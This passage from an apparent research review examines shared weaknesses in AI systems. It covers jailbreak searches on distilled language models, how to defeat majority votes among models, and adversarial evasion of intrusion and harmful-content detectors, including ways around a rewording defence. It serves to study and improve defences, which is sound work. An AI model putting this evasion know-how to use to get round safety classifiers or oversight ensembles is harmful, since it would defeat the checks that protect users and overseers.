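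#### Language models trained on the same teacher's outputs

Developers often train language models on text written by a stronger model, a practice called distillation. To test how distillation affects shared weaknesses, the researchers trained two pools of models on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, then on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. One pool had eight models from five developers, and the other had five Qwen models and one Llama model.

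The attack automatically searched for text that made models comply when added to a harmful request. The table gives the average number of inputs needed over 100 requests. The figures for a majority were calculated from the published SAR values.

| Pool and target | Before distillation | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models: defeat all | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
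| Eight models: defeat five | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Six models: defeat all | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Six models: defeat four | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Both pools became easier to defeat. Most of the fall in the eight-model pool came after the first teacher, and nearly all of it in the six-model pool came after the second.

Part of the decline may come from weaker individual models. In a separate pool of ten small models, distillation lowered average individual robustness by 5.3% and the SAR for defeating 85% of the pool by 15.0%. The larger fall in SAR fits the idea that models inherit weaknesses from a shared teacher. But the study had no pool in which each model learned from a different teacher, so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from sharing one.

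#### What this means for voting

SAR treats models separately, so an attacker can use a different input for each. To defeat a majority vote, an attacker needs a single input that defeats more than half of the models. In the four-model example, an input that defeats models 1, 2 and 3 also defeats the vote. If no input defeats more than two models, the attacker can at best force a tie. The SAR for defeating all four models can still be 0.5 in both cases.

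After both rounds of distillation, defeating four of the six models took an average of 1.08 inputs per request. Since every request needs at least one input, a single input must have been enough for at least 92% of them. A majority vote among these models on whether to comply would therefore usually have failed.

The average for defeating five models in the eight-model pool was still 1.8, so a vote would have withstood this search on some requests. An attacker targeting the vote could do better by focusing on the five weakest models instead of starting with all eight.

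### Detectors for network intrusions

Security detectors are a practical test because attackers have a clear reason to evade them. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) compared 15 detectors that classify network traffic records as normal or malicious. Alatawi used eight methods to alter malicious records so that one neural network would classify them as normal, then tested all the detectors on the altered records.

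The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) on test data that included the altered records. The last column gives the share of altered records classified as normal.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Altered records that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 single detectors | 0.79 | 56% |
| Best single detector (LightGBM) | 0.91 | – |
| Plain ensembles, average of three | 0.87 | 52–60% |
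| Single detectors with adversarial training, average | 0.82 | 25% |
| Ensemble with adversarial training | 0.98 | 3% |

The plain ensembles each combined detectors that had done well on unaltered traffic. They scored below LightGBM and a small neural network, which reached 0.89. LightGBM, however, is itself a combination of 100 decision trees. Records altered with projected gradient descent got past the plain ensembles up to 98% of the time. The pool of detectors used to build the ensembles included the network used to make the altered records, and the other detectors evidently shared many of its weaknesses.

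Adversarial training made the biggest difference. The best ensemble combined LightGBM detectors trained on altered records, but one such detector already scored 0.95 on Alatawi's overall robustness index, compared with 0.98 for the ensemble. These detectors also had a third class for altered records, so their balanced accuracy isn't directly comparable with that of the plain ensembles. (The paper's abstract gives 41% instead of 56% as the share that passed the single detectors.)

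The 3% figure probably understates the risk from a new attack, because the ensemble was trained on the same eight methods used to test it and the attacker never targeted it directly. A separate classifier identified which method had altered a record with 97% accuracy, so the methods leave recognisable traces that the ensemble may have learned to spot.

### Detectors for harmful posts

Text classifiers with different designs can also fail on the same inputs. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which texts altered to fool one type of neural network also fooled two others 84.9% and 90.2% of the time.

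Their own defence uses a language model to reword each post several times, then averages the scores that five detectors give the original and every new version. Rewording may remove misspellings or odd synonyms that fool a detector.

Chai and colleagues assumed that attackers know how the detector works, and tested four types of attack. When the task was to spot rumours in tweets about news events, the most successful type of attack fooled an ordinary BERT classifier 75.0% of the time. Rewording lowered this rate to 31.9%, and using five detectors instead of one lowered it to 19.7%.

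The full system combines five detectors, learns how much weight to give each prediction, and trains on attacks. Against a type of attack left out of training, it failed 13.2% of the time, compared with 16.8% for a version with all five detectors but no adversarial training and 23.1% to 31.8% for versions with a single detector. The ensemble therefore helped more than adversarial training here, even though all five detectors were BERT or related models.

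The result may depend on the attacks, which were general-purpose methods from earlier research, not designed for this system. An attacker could look for changes to an input that still work after many rewordings, similar to how later attacks on the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence averaged out its random changes.

### Text classifiers on data from a new source

Detectors can also fail together when they learn the same misleading pattern from their training data. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes hate-speech classifiers that focus on particular slurs or names of minority groups and miss hate expressed differently on another platform. Researchers have tried to reduce this problem by pooling datasets from several platforms.

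Training a classifier on several datasets together doesn't stop it from learning shortcuts tied to particular datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers for malicious prompts on 18 datasets, leaving each one out of training in turn. AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks malicious prompts above harmless ones, was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher in ordinary tests, where the training and test data came from the same datasets. Between 28% and 44% of the most influential features were such shortcuts.

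One cause may be that some datasets contain attacks and others contain ordinary prompts, so recognising the source helps a classifier guess the label. A separate classifier identified the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Ensemble members trained on the same 18 datasets would probably learn many of the same shortcuts.

New types of attack cause a similar drop. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) tested a detector for instructions hidden in text to hijack a language model. The detector scored 100% on a random split but 75.5% when most of the test attacks belonged to three types left out of training. The random split was too easy, because 70.1% of its test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

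In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared five established methods of training for robustness with ordinary fine-tuning on 20 text datasets covering five tasks, and found no significant overall improvement in out-of-distribution robustness.

Tools meant to catch shared errors also perform worse on unfamiliar data. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims that two models had both accepted. On familiar datasets, it ranked a shared error above a correct agreement 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On unseen datasets, this fell to between 64% and 66%.
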